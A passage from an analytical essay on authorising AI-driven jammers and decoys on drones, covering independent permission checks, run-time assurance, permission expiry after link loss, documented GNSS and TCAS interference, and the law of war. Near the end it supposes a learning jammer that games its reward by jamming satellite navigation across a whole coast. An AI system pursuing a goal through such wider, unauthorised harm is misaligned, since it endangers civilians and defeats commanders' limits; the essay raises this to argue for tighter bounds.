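If every item had been within its limit, the check would have allowed the jamming. Here it can narrow the proposal to band A and the ten minutes before noon. The narrower jamming may not work against this radar, so the AI has to assess whether it is still worth proposing. If the drone had been outside the northern bay, the check would have refused the proposal because narrowing it would not have helped.

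Whether it allows or refuses a proposal, the check records the proposal, the permission it used, the result and the time. Once the link is back, headquarters can find out what the drone did during the outage and what the check stopped. A long list of refusals would be worth investigating, since it could mean that the AI keeps proposing things it should not, or that the commander set the limits too tightly.

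### Rules that a radio can read

The closest public precedent is DARPA's neXt Generation (XG) programme, which in the 2000s worked on radios that find idle frequencies and use them without disturbing anyone who already has a right to them. The *XG Communications Program Information Briefing* (2005) shows a radio sending each request to a "policy reasoner", which returns yes, no, or yes with additional constraints. Operators could download new rules to the radio and revoke old ones.

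*Policy-Based Cognitive Radios* (Wilkins, Denker and colleagues, 2007) describes the reasoner that the research institute SRI International built for the programme. One component of the radio proposes transmissions, and the reasoner checks them against rules written in a formal language. Some rules permit a transmission under stated conditions, and others forbid it. If a request is incomplete, the reasoner returns the conditions that would make it acceptable, and the radio can submit a new request that meets them. If the reasoner cannot establish permission in the time available, the radio is not allowed to transmit.

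The rules can be specific. For a conference in Dublin, Denker, Elenius and colleagues wrote rules that opened ten channels to radios within 15 km of the city centre, and two more only to radios within 400 m of the centre of Trinity College (*Demonstration of a Policy Engine for Spectrum Sharing*, 2007). Other rules let a radio use some bands more freely during a natural disaster than on an ordinary day. Staff could express much of a military restricted frequency list in the same way.

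SRI's reasoner was also fast. With more than 50 rules loaded, it handled about 200 requests a second on an ordinary laptop, an average of 5 milliseconds each, against a requirement of less than 50 milliseconds. A 5-millisecond delay would hardly matter even if a missile were so close that the crew had only two seconds to respond. But a designer would also need to know the longest delay, because a reasoner that treats a late answer as a refusal would withhold a decoy whenever it ran too slowly.

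The field evidence is thinner than the laboratory results. Shared Spectrum, which ran a demonstration at Fort A.P. Hill in Virginia in August 2006, said that six mobile XG radios shared spectrum with military and commercial radios without harming them, according to Urgent Communications' *Demonstration tests reliability of smart radios*. Denker and colleagues explain that those radios used Shared Spectrum's reasoner, which was simpler than SRI's, and that SRI's ran only on recorded data. Shared Spectrum later tested its software at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground on radios already in military service, according to Microwave Journal's *Shared Spectrum Successfully Demonstrates Military Radios*.

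Some radios did not process the policy rules on board. *Efficient Dynamic Spectrum Access Implementation* (Perich, Morgan and colleagues, 2010) describes fitting the company's software to several military radios. Two newer designs processed the rules themselves, while an Army radio called EPLRS-XF relied on a separate network-management tool to process them. Two tactical radios from Thales and Harris had too little computing power, so another device worked out the permitted frequencies and loaded them into the radios as a list. A radio with only a list would presumably keep using it after losing contact, even if it had moved somewhere with different rules. A drone that has to apply limits on place and time by itself needs to process the full rules on board.

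XG's task was also easier than a jammer's would be. Many of its rules required radios to listen first and stay off any frequency where they detected another user. Applied to a jammer, those rules would forbid jamming. Rules about band, place, time and type of operation carry over, but a jammer also needs rules about whose signals it may jam.

IEEE has tried to standardise machine-readable rules of this kind. *Policy Language for Dynamic Spectrum Access Systems* (IEEE, 2020) defines a language based on first-order logic, a formal system in which each rule has a single meaning, so that different organisations can exchange rules without misreading them. It builds on an older standard, IEEE 1900.5, which sets out requirements for such a language and for the systems around it. According to IEEE, the working group for IEEE 1900.5 concedes that the older standard was "not so useful" to people developing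 applications. That standard became inactive in March 2022, and in February 2024 IEEE approved a project to revise it. The standards show that people can write spectrum permissions unambiguously enough for a machine to apply, but they do not ensure that any device complies with them.

### Keeping the check apart from the software it limits

SRI's reasoner could deny permission to transmit but could not physically stop the radio from transmitting. Wilkins and colleagues require that the radio not transmit without approval, and expect engineers to certify that each type of radio follows the reasoner's answers correctly. That may be enough for a conventional radio, but it is less reassuring for a jammer whose software changes as it learns, because the same software would both propose effects and have to comply with refusals.

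A physical inhibit, such as the CH-47 helicopter's switch for its missile detector or the keyed switch for an Aegis warship's launchers, does not depend on that software. But neither switch can allow one band while blocking another. A designer could combine the two approaches by having the permission check operate the switch, so that the jammer's transmitter has no power until the check allows a specific effect.

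Engineers have long used a similar arrangement, the Simplex architecture, to control machines with software that they cannot fully verify. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. A complex controller normally runs the machine. A monitor watches for danger and, if necessary, hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. According to *S3A* (2012), Simplex has improved the safety of remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and advanced avionics. The paper also describes a version with the monitor and simple controller on a separate chip. On the drone, this separation would keep a fault in the AI's processor from changing the check.

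Checks that operate while a machine is running are called run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which they succeeded. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot fainted in a tight turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed the student three times to recover. A ground-collision system on the aircraft then levelled the wings and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The radio link worked throughout but could not help a pilot who had fainted, so the safeguard had to be on board.

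Hobbs and colleagues also explain why a check has to look ahead. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop. A drone just inside the authorised area may start an effect that continues after it has left. The check should therefore confirm that the permission covers the effect's whole expected duration, and shorten or refuse any effect that would outlast the permission. This matters most for decoys because nobody can recall them.

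A well-designed check does not depend on how the controller it limits works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore need not verify the check again each time they change the controller. This is probably the best answer that advocates of adaptive responses have to the difficulty of testing a jammer that learns. Even if the jammer composed a signal only a second ago, the check can compare the signal's frequency band with the permission. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the controller itself. A jammer could stay within every limit and still choose a response that fails to stop a missile.

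Civil aviation has a standard for this arrangement, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written with drones in mind. It covers parts not developed to normal aviation standards, including machine-learning software. A safety monitor watches such a part and can switch to a recovery function if the part misbehaves. The standard's listed examples include a ground-collision system and a machine-learning autopilot, but no jammer. It gives manufacturers a recognised design to follow but doesn't report how often such systems have worked.

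Researchers still regard this approach as a practical way to use learning systems that they cannot fully verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes giving a learning component authority only while the assumptions behind its safety hold. Engineers have to design the rule for withdrawing that authority separately for each use, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The rule for a permission check is simpler than most because a commander has already written down the limits.

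### When the permission is out of date

The check can confirm that a permission is genuine but not that the commander would still give it. Suppose the drone receives a 60-minute permission at minute 0 and loses its link at minute 20. At minute 30, a rescue operation begins nearby, and headquarters adds the rescuers' radio frequency to the list that friendly forces must not jam. The drone cannot receive the update, so its check will still allow it to jam that frequency for the remaining 30 minutes of the permission.

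A shorter permission would reduce this period. But if the link stays down until minute 90, the drone will also spend longer without permission, and its defences will be off if a missile comes during that time. The table below compares several lengths, assuming that headquarters renews each permission the moment it runs out, as long as the link works.

| Length of each permission | Last permission expires | Time on outdated authority | Time with no permission before minute 90 |
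|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | Minute 24 | None | 66 minutes |
| 15 minutes | Minute 30 | None | 60 minutes |
| 40 minutes | Minute 40 | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 60 minutes | Minute 60 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 120 minutes | Minute 120 | 60 minutes | None |

Between minutes 30 and 90, a shorter permission reduces the outdated period but adds an equal amount of time without defences. The 6-minute permission looks worse than the 15-minute one because it removes the defences sooner without preventing anything. This is clear only in hindsight, since the rescue could have begun at minute 25.

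When choosing the length, the staff can estimate how quickly permissions go out of date. If relevant changes occur at random, once every ten hours on average, the chance that at least one has occurred after t hours without contact is:

1 − e^(−t/10)

If changes come once every ten hours on average, the chance that a drone's permission is outdated is about 10% after one hour, 45% after six and 91% after 24. In a busy area with a change every hour, it is 63% after one hour. These figures overstate the danger, because an outdated permission does harm only if the drone also uses it in a way that the change should have prevented. They are still a reason to issue shorter permissions in crowded places.

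The staff could set a separate time limit for each of the drone's permissions. The new rescue frequency is a reason not to jam, but it does not affect whether to release a flare. Permission to jam could therefore expire after 15 minutes, while permission to release decoys could last the whole flight.

### Stopping or continuing after expiry

Civil regulators have had to choose expiry times for transmission permits on real radios. The US Citizens Broadband Radio Service lets private networks share a band with government radars. Each transmitter must repeatedly request permission from an automated administrator and may transmit only until the expiry time in the latest reply, according to Google Cloud's documentation for its administrator service. Nokia's *CBSD heartbeat parameters* describes one such device, which stops transmitting within 60 seconds if its timer runs out before a reply arrives.

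At first, transmitters had to check in roughly every five minutes. In 2023, the NTIA, which manages the US government's own use of spectrum, asked for transmitters outside the neighbourhoods of protected areas to be allowed up to 24 hours between check-ins (NTIA, 2023). The longer interval makes them much more robust to a temporary loss of connection, according to the Wireless Innovation Forum's *Evolution of CBRS* (2024). Most administrators were still expected to require a check-in within six hours (Communications Daily, *Recent CBRS Updates Could Mean 'Dramatic Improvement' for Users*, 2024). The technology would have supported any of these intervals, but the regulators allowed the longest one only where a transmitter that was out of contact was unlikely to disturb a radar.

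The civil devices stop transmitting when their permission expires, and SRI's reasoner likewise kept a radio silent unless it could establish permission. The F-16's ground-collision system, by contrast, acts when the pilot does nothing. Each default suits its purpose, because a silent transmitter loses only some capacity, while an F-16 that stays in a dive will crash.

The Simplex architecture needs a fallback that engineers can prove safe, and *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) says such a fallback can be difficult to create. For a jammer, the obvious fallback is silence, which is trivial to build. But silence that is safe for the harbour may be fatal for the aircraft. The commander or a higher authority has to decide which of the two should bear the risk, because engineers cannot settle that.

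The answer will probably differ between effects. The defaults below are one reasonable set for the drone and the transport aircraft.

| Effect | After the permission expires | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys against an approaching missile | Continue, up to a fixed number | A mistake wastes a decoy, while a refusal may lose the aircraft |
| Jamming a radar that is following the aircraft | Crew must approve each effect; the drone turns away instead | The jamming may affect others, and people on board can still judge it |
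| Jamming to help other aircraft attack | Stop | Nobody on board can confirm that the attack is still going ahead |

Calling an effect "defensive" does not settle what the platform should do by default when the link is lost, because jamming in self-defence can also disrupt a civilian port. It also matters whether the platform has a crew, as it did in the Pentagon's 2012 rule on lost communications. A commander may accept the loss of a drone to avoid jamming the port, but would have more reason to hesitate if people were on board.

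People who want a person to approve every effect would choose a simpler default for the drone. It should stop all effects outside itself when the link is lost, because nobody can then approve them. On the transport aircraft, the crew can approve effects without a link, so losing contact changes much less. Requiring approval therefore has the greatest drawbacks for uncrewed aircraft, although some of the harm may fall on the people a drone protects.

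A default that lets decoys continue is in effect a second permission that starts when the first one ends. The commander should consider it as carefully as the first and give it its own expiry, such as the end of the flight. Otherwise, a 60-minute permission could become open-ended without anyone intending it.

### What the check has to take on trust

A permission check can enforce some limits much better than others, and the ones it enforces well don't require anyone to identify the radar on the coast. It can read the time from its own clock, measure whether the transmitter stays within the permitted band, and count decoy releases. It can also get the drone's position from satellite navigation and compare it with other instruments. If the satellite signal disappears, the position becomes less certain, and the check should allow effects only in a correspondingly smaller area.

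A permission that depends on threat class, such as one to jam "missile battery radars", is different because the only evidence of the class may come from the classifier that the check is supposed to limit. The check then enforces the permission only as well as the classifier identifies hostile emitters. If the classifier labels a fishing boat's radar as a missile battery radar, the label will match the permission and the check will allow the jamming.

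The ASTM standard addresses this kind of problem by barring safety components from directly using data from an unassured source. A separate component must first validate the data and check them for consistency. This works well for a position, which the laws of motion constrain, but less well for an identity. If a fishing boat's radar resembles a missile battery's, the drone's other measurements may not reveal the mistake.

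SRI's reasoner relied on the radio for much more than identity. Wilkins and colleagues made it stateless, so it stores nothing between requests, because a reasoner with a memory might be nearly impossible to verify. The radio therefore has to supply the relevant facts with each request, including its own location. A stateless check also cannot keep count of decoys. On the drone, a simple counter in the dispenser and an independent feed from the clock and navigation system could supply these facts without involving the AI.

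Testers can examine these limits more directly than they can examine a classifier. Boksiner and colleagues propose laboratory tests in which engineers simulate a changing position, time or signal environment and check whether the radio still obeys its rules, including when several apply at once. Their paper gives no results. A similar test of how the drone's check enforces the limits on band, place and time would not need a library of enemy radars.

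The verifiable limits can also make the classifier's labels more reliable. In the earlier example of 10,000 signals, only 9% of the classifier's threat labels were right. Suppose the drone receives the same signals, but its permission covers only a band and a stretch of coast that contain 8 of the 10 threats and 1,000 of the harmless signals. If the classifier's error rates stay the same, it will raise about 8 correct alarms and 10 false ones within those limits. About 44% of the labels that can start an effect will then be right, and the number of false effects will fall from about 100 to 10. However, the drone cannot respond to the two threats outside the limits.

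The real improvement may be smaller, because the harmless radars most likely to fool the classifier are those that resemble the battery's, and they may well use the same band on the same stretch of coast. If the ferry carries such a radar through the northern bay before noon, the radar's signature, band, location and time of use will all pass the check, and the drone will be allowed to jam it.

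## How much harm a mistaken electronic effect can do

If the drone jams the ferry's radar, supporters of lighter rules expect little harm, because a jammer does not explode and its signal ends when someone switches it off. The US exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force makes most sense if electronic effects are harmless to people and easy to reverse.

### The case for lighter rules

Jamming often replaces a more harmful response, such as a missile strike, which nobody can undo. Even a missile that hits the right target drops debris on whoever is below.

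Holding back from jamming can also lead to deaths. A Lieber Institute essay on the law of jamming gives the example of several armed drones using satellite navigation to reach a military headquarters. If the defenders wait until they are sure no civilian receiver is in range, the drones may arrive first.

Airliners can also fly without satellite navigation, using ground beacons, inertial instruments that track the aircraft's own movement, or directions from controllers. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025, and its summary links none of them to interference. This is only moderately reassuring, because countries completed just 63% of accident reports for 2019 to 2023 in line with their treaty obligations.

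### Interference with satellite navigation

Signals from navigation satellites are weak, so a jammer can drown them out over a wide area. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) summarises the best public figures, which come from data that aircraft record automatically. Aircraft lost the GPS signal 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 times in 2023, 56.1 times in 2024 and, provisionally, 57.1 times in 2025. The 2025 rate is about one loss for every 18 flights, although a single flight may have several.

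Between 2023 and 2025, reported jamming increased by 67% and reported spoofing, which feeds a receiver false signals, by 193%, according to IATA. Recorded signal losses rose by only 43% over the same period. Pilots may have become more willing to report interference, but the recorded losses probably also leave out many cases of spoofing, because a spoofed receiver can still show a position.

In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover, which weakens the claim that jamming is reversible. An airliner flying at 800 km/h covers 400 km in 30 minutes, so it could carry the fault into another country's airspace after the jamming has stopped.

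The terrain warning system may fail or issue a false alert to pull up. The aircraft may also lose its collision warnings or broadcast a false position. Pilots usually notice jamming at once, but spoofing can show them a false position without warning. IATA considers spoofing the greater danger.

IATA, an airline association, describes military forces as the most significant source of deliberate interference with civil aviation. Some states have continued interfering despite requests from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. Interference also occurs outside war zones. *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (2026), which IATA and another airline association, ALTA, wrote for an ICAO meeting in June, reports a significant increase in signal losses since September 2025, mainly over Mexico, Panama, Colombia, Venezuela and the Caribbean.

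The figures do not record whether a person or a machine started any of the transmissions, and they include losses from other causes, such as solar storms and faulty television transmitters. They are evidence of how far the harm from jamming can spread, but they do not measure how often automatic jammers make mistakes.

### False collision warnings near Washington

On 1 March 2025, aircraft near Washington's Reagan National Airport received false alerts from TCAS, the system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision. At a Senate hearing later that month, Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the alerts by testing counter-drone equipment on a frequency similar to the one TCAS uses, despite a warning from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) not to do so (Fortune, 2025). The FAA's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, confirmed this account when asked, according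 to FlightGlobal.

Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrats on two House committees, gave more detail from an FAA briefing in a letter (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). During the first week of March, TCAS issued ten mistaken instructions to manoeuvre, and three aircraft broke off their landings. The FAA traced the alerts to a Secret Service system at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the system for a particular frequency range, with filters to protect neighbouring bands, and determined that the Secret Service had operated it outside those terms. The FAA also received no notice that the system was on.

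Larsen and Thompson still wanted to know whether the Secret Service had been running a test or responding to a possible drone, and the Department of Homeland Security had opened an internal investigation. Neither their letter nor Rocheleau's answer establishes whether a person or software started the transmission. Automation was involved on the aircraft, where TCAS turned interference into instructions that pilots have only seconds to follow.

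A permission check on the equipment could have blocked a frequency outside the approved range. But if the fault was a missing filter, the check would have had to measure what the antenna transmitted, because the selected frequency might have been correct.

Precautions against side effects can also cause disruption. In February 2026, the FAA briefly closed El Paso's airport to all traffic because of safety concerns about the Army's tests of an anti-drone laser nearby, according to sources cited in *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025* (Shepardson, 2026). The reported concern was the laser itself, not whether a person or software would fire it.

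### Friendly forces, rescuers and escalation

Some of the aircraft that received false alerts near Washington belonged to the US Coast Guard, so one part of the government had disrupted another. Armed forces have a "cease buzzer" order to stop jamming because they expect to disrupt their own side in battle too. They have little reason to publish how often they jam their own radios, so the order is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. The order applies whether an operator or a machine started the jamming.

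The examples involving emergency services are hypothetical and do not depend on automation. Robert Lawless and Hitoshi Nasu, in Articles of War's *Electronic Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), consider jamming that keeps rescuers from the site of an earthquake and jamming that cuts off a hospital's communications. They note that hospitals do not transmit a special kind of signal or necessarily use a special frequency. A classifier may therefore be unable to recognise a hospital's radio traffic, and military staff would have to find out about it beforehand. Even temporary jamming can be fatal, because someone awaiting rescue can die if radios fail for ten minutes.

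An electronic signal can also provoke a lethal response. In 2003, an American F-16 destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. The radar was tracking the aircraft rather than jamming it, but the incident shows that a signal that damages nothing can look like the start of an attack. The Patriot system operated largely automatically, although the F-16's pilot decided to fire.

In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Gallego warned that if autonomous weapons harmed allied troops or civilians in a country that hosts US forces, that country might restrict American bases or overflights. An opponent would then have a reason to trick a hastily fielded system into causing such an incident. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June to six questions, including how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire, both from weapons and from software that recommends targets, and whether the department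 had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory.

Gallego was warning about autonomous weapons in general, not reporting incidents. The danger may still be greater for jammers than their mild physical effects suggest. An opponent who can imitate a missile battery's radar might trick the transport aircraft into jamming a host country's port, and the host government may be angry even if nobody is hurt. A commander who sets an action threshold by estimating the harm from mistaken jamming should therefore include the possible loss of a base.

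### Whether jamming is an "attack"

Military doctrine calls jamming "electronic attack" whatever its consequences, but the law of war uses "attack" more narrowly. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, defines attacks as acts of violence, whether in offence or defence. The United States has not joined the treaty (*Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, Articles of War), but Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, regard its main rules on the conduct of hostilities as customary law, which binds every state.

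If jamming is an attack, commanders must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, and hold back if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They would have trouble meeting the duty to verify if they let a jammer start automatically on a threat label with a 9% chance of being right when the crew had time to check. If jamming is not an attack, commanders still have a vaguer duty to take constant care to spare civilians.

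According to Articles of War, jamming is generally not an attack, because its effects are temporary and non-destructive, and in some circumstances forces may direct it at civilian equipment. Biggio and Kastelic are stricter about civilian equipment, arguing that even military operations short of an attack must generally be directed at military objectives.

The main dispute is whether jamming that makes something crash counts as an attack. In the example from Maxime Nijs's Lieber Institute essay, the defenders jam the drones' satellite navigation, and one drone veers into an apartment building. Nijs considers this jamming an attack because the defenders could expect some of the drones to crash. The legal scholar William Boothby calls similar cyber operations "parrying" and does not count them as attacks, since the defender deflects the enemy's violence without choosing where it lands. Nijs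 replies that the harm only has to be reasonably foreseeable. Both would distinguish such jamming from deliberately steering a drone into a chosen target.

Many governments now favour a broader definition for cyber operations. Biggio and Kastelic found 24 whose national positions mention the issue. Twelve would count at least some operations that stop a system working without damaging it, six require physical harm or something equivalent, and six have not taken a clear position. One of the twelve includes even temporary and reversible loss of service. The table applies these readings to jamming, although the governments were writing about computer networks.

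| Reading | Blanking a radar briefly, with no accident expected | Jamming drones that may crash in a town |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable physical harm | Not an attack | Attack |
| "Parrying" | Not an attack | Not an attack, if the defender does not choose where they land |
| Loss of function, including temporary loss | Attack | Attack |

Denmark's military academy, the Royal Danish Defence College, has also identified a need to clarify how the law applies to particular electronic effects.

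### Indirect harm and telecommunications law

The fishing boat that runs aground in fog doesn't fit clearly in either column. If the aircraft's crew know that boats nearby depend on radar, Nijs's reasoning would make the jamming an attack and the grounding incidental harm that they must weigh. Articles of War is more cautious. It describes jamming as clearly an attack if it is intended to cause a collision, but as debatable if the collision is merely foreseeable. The essay also raises the case of a force that jams navigation over the high seas because it expects modern ships to have inertial instruments, which an old fishing boat may lack.

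Israel's position on cyber operations, as Biggio and Kastelic describe it, is closer to Nijs's reading. Israel requires physical damage, but it counts a loss of function that is a step in causing that damage. Its example is cutting power to a military airfield when this is expected to make an aircraft crash. Blinding a harbour's radar as a ship enters in fog could fit the same pattern.

An attack can be lawful even if it causes foreseeable harm. The commander has to weigh that harm against the expected military advantage, which Nijs argues should count for less if the jamming may not work. In a crowded city, the commander may also have to use conventional air defences instead if they are available and likely to harm fewer civilians. The law generally judges this decision by what the commander could expect beforehand, so the commander can make it in an advance authorisation that covers the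 places where a drone might fall.

The International Committee of the Red Cross interprets the First Geneva Convention as a ban on intentionally disrupting a hospital's medical communications, even if the jamming does not count as an attack. Lawless and Nasu worry that this rule is hard to apply when military and medical signals look alike.

The false alerts near Washington happened in peacetime, so the law of war does not cover them. A US statute governed the Secret Service's use of counter-drone equipment, and the agency had to coordinate its transmissions with the FAA. Internationally, Inside GNSS treats satellite-navigation jamming as a matter of telecommunications law, and IATA lists the International Telecommunication Union's regulations among the controls on interference. It is disputed whether telecommunications law still applies between countries at war. Because that dispute concerns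 only the warring countries, it seems to give a force less of an excuse for disrupting a neutral country's airliners.

### Legal review of jammers

SIPRI (2017), a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty also applies in peacetime, according to Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026).

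The words "means or method" are broader than "weapon" in the everyday sense, so they may cover a jammer even if "weapon" does not. In cases of doubt, the ICRC advises asking the authority that reviews weapons. It also warns that legality depends on how a force expects to use a device. A review of a jammer for use over the open sea would therefore not settle whether using it beside a port was lawful.

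The United States is not bound by Article 36 as a treaty, and lawyers do not generally regard the article as customary law, but the Pentagon requires legal reviews as a matter of policy. The U.S. Department of Defense (2017) told SIPRI that this policy covered non-lethal weapons, so calling a jammer non-lethal would not exempt it from review. The policy did not specifically require reviews of new methods of warfare, although lawyers advised on them where appropriate. An American force that began using an old jammer in a new way might therefore not have needed a new formal review.

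The ICRC guidance calls for another review when a modification alters a weapon's function. An adaptive jammer that composes a new signal against the same kind of radar probably still has the same function. If it learns to defeat the radar by disrupting satellite navigation, the case for a new review is much stronger, because the jamming now puts different people at risk. Reviewers could avoid part of this problem by assessing the limits on what the jammer may transmit as well as its initial signals.

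### Which effects could start automatically

The electronic effects that "non-lethal and reversible" is supposed to describe differ widely in their consequences.

| Effect | Reach | Duration and reversibility | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning away or switching off one's own radar | Mainly the aircraft itself | The crew can usually reverse it | The crew and aircraft nearby |
| Releasing decoys | Close to the aircraft | Brief, but nobody can recall them | Mainly the crew, who have fewer left |
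| Jamming one radar | Users of the same band within range | The signal stops at once, but an accident is permanent | Ships, aircraft and ports |
| Jamming or spoofing satellite navigation | Potentially a large region | Receivers may need more than 30 minutes to recover | Airliners, ships and friendly forces |
| Jamming an armed drone's guidance | Wherever the drone comes down | A crash is permanent | People on the ground |
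| Using high-power lasers or microwaves | Whatever the beam reaches | Damage or injury may be permanent | People and equipment in the beam |

People who want approval for every effect would not let any of these start automatically. If they made exceptions, the first two rows would be the obvious choice, because a mistake there mostly harms the aircraft's own side. Evidence from civil aviation supports their refusal to go further, at least for satellite navigation, since a few seconds of jamming may cause half an hour of trouble even if the crew then switch off the jammer.

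Advance authorisation is easier to defend for automatic decoys and turns than for automatic jamming. It could also be defended for briefly jamming a single radar where staff have checked who else uses the band. Automatic jamming of armed drones may be justified over open sea, where a diverted drone is unlikely to hit anyone, but over a town the commander would need to compare where the drones would probably crash with what they would otherwise destroy. A threat label alone is a poor reason to start jamming satellite navigation or firing a high-power beam.

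Advocates of adaptive systems could accept the same boundaries and let the software choose the response within them. But learning can lead a system to a more harmful kind of response. A jammer rewarded whenever a radar loses the aircraft may learn to disrupt satellite navigation across the whole coast because that works better than jamming the radar. The commander would therefore have to limit the bands and the area the jammer can affect, because a permission that specified only the goal would allow the wider harm.
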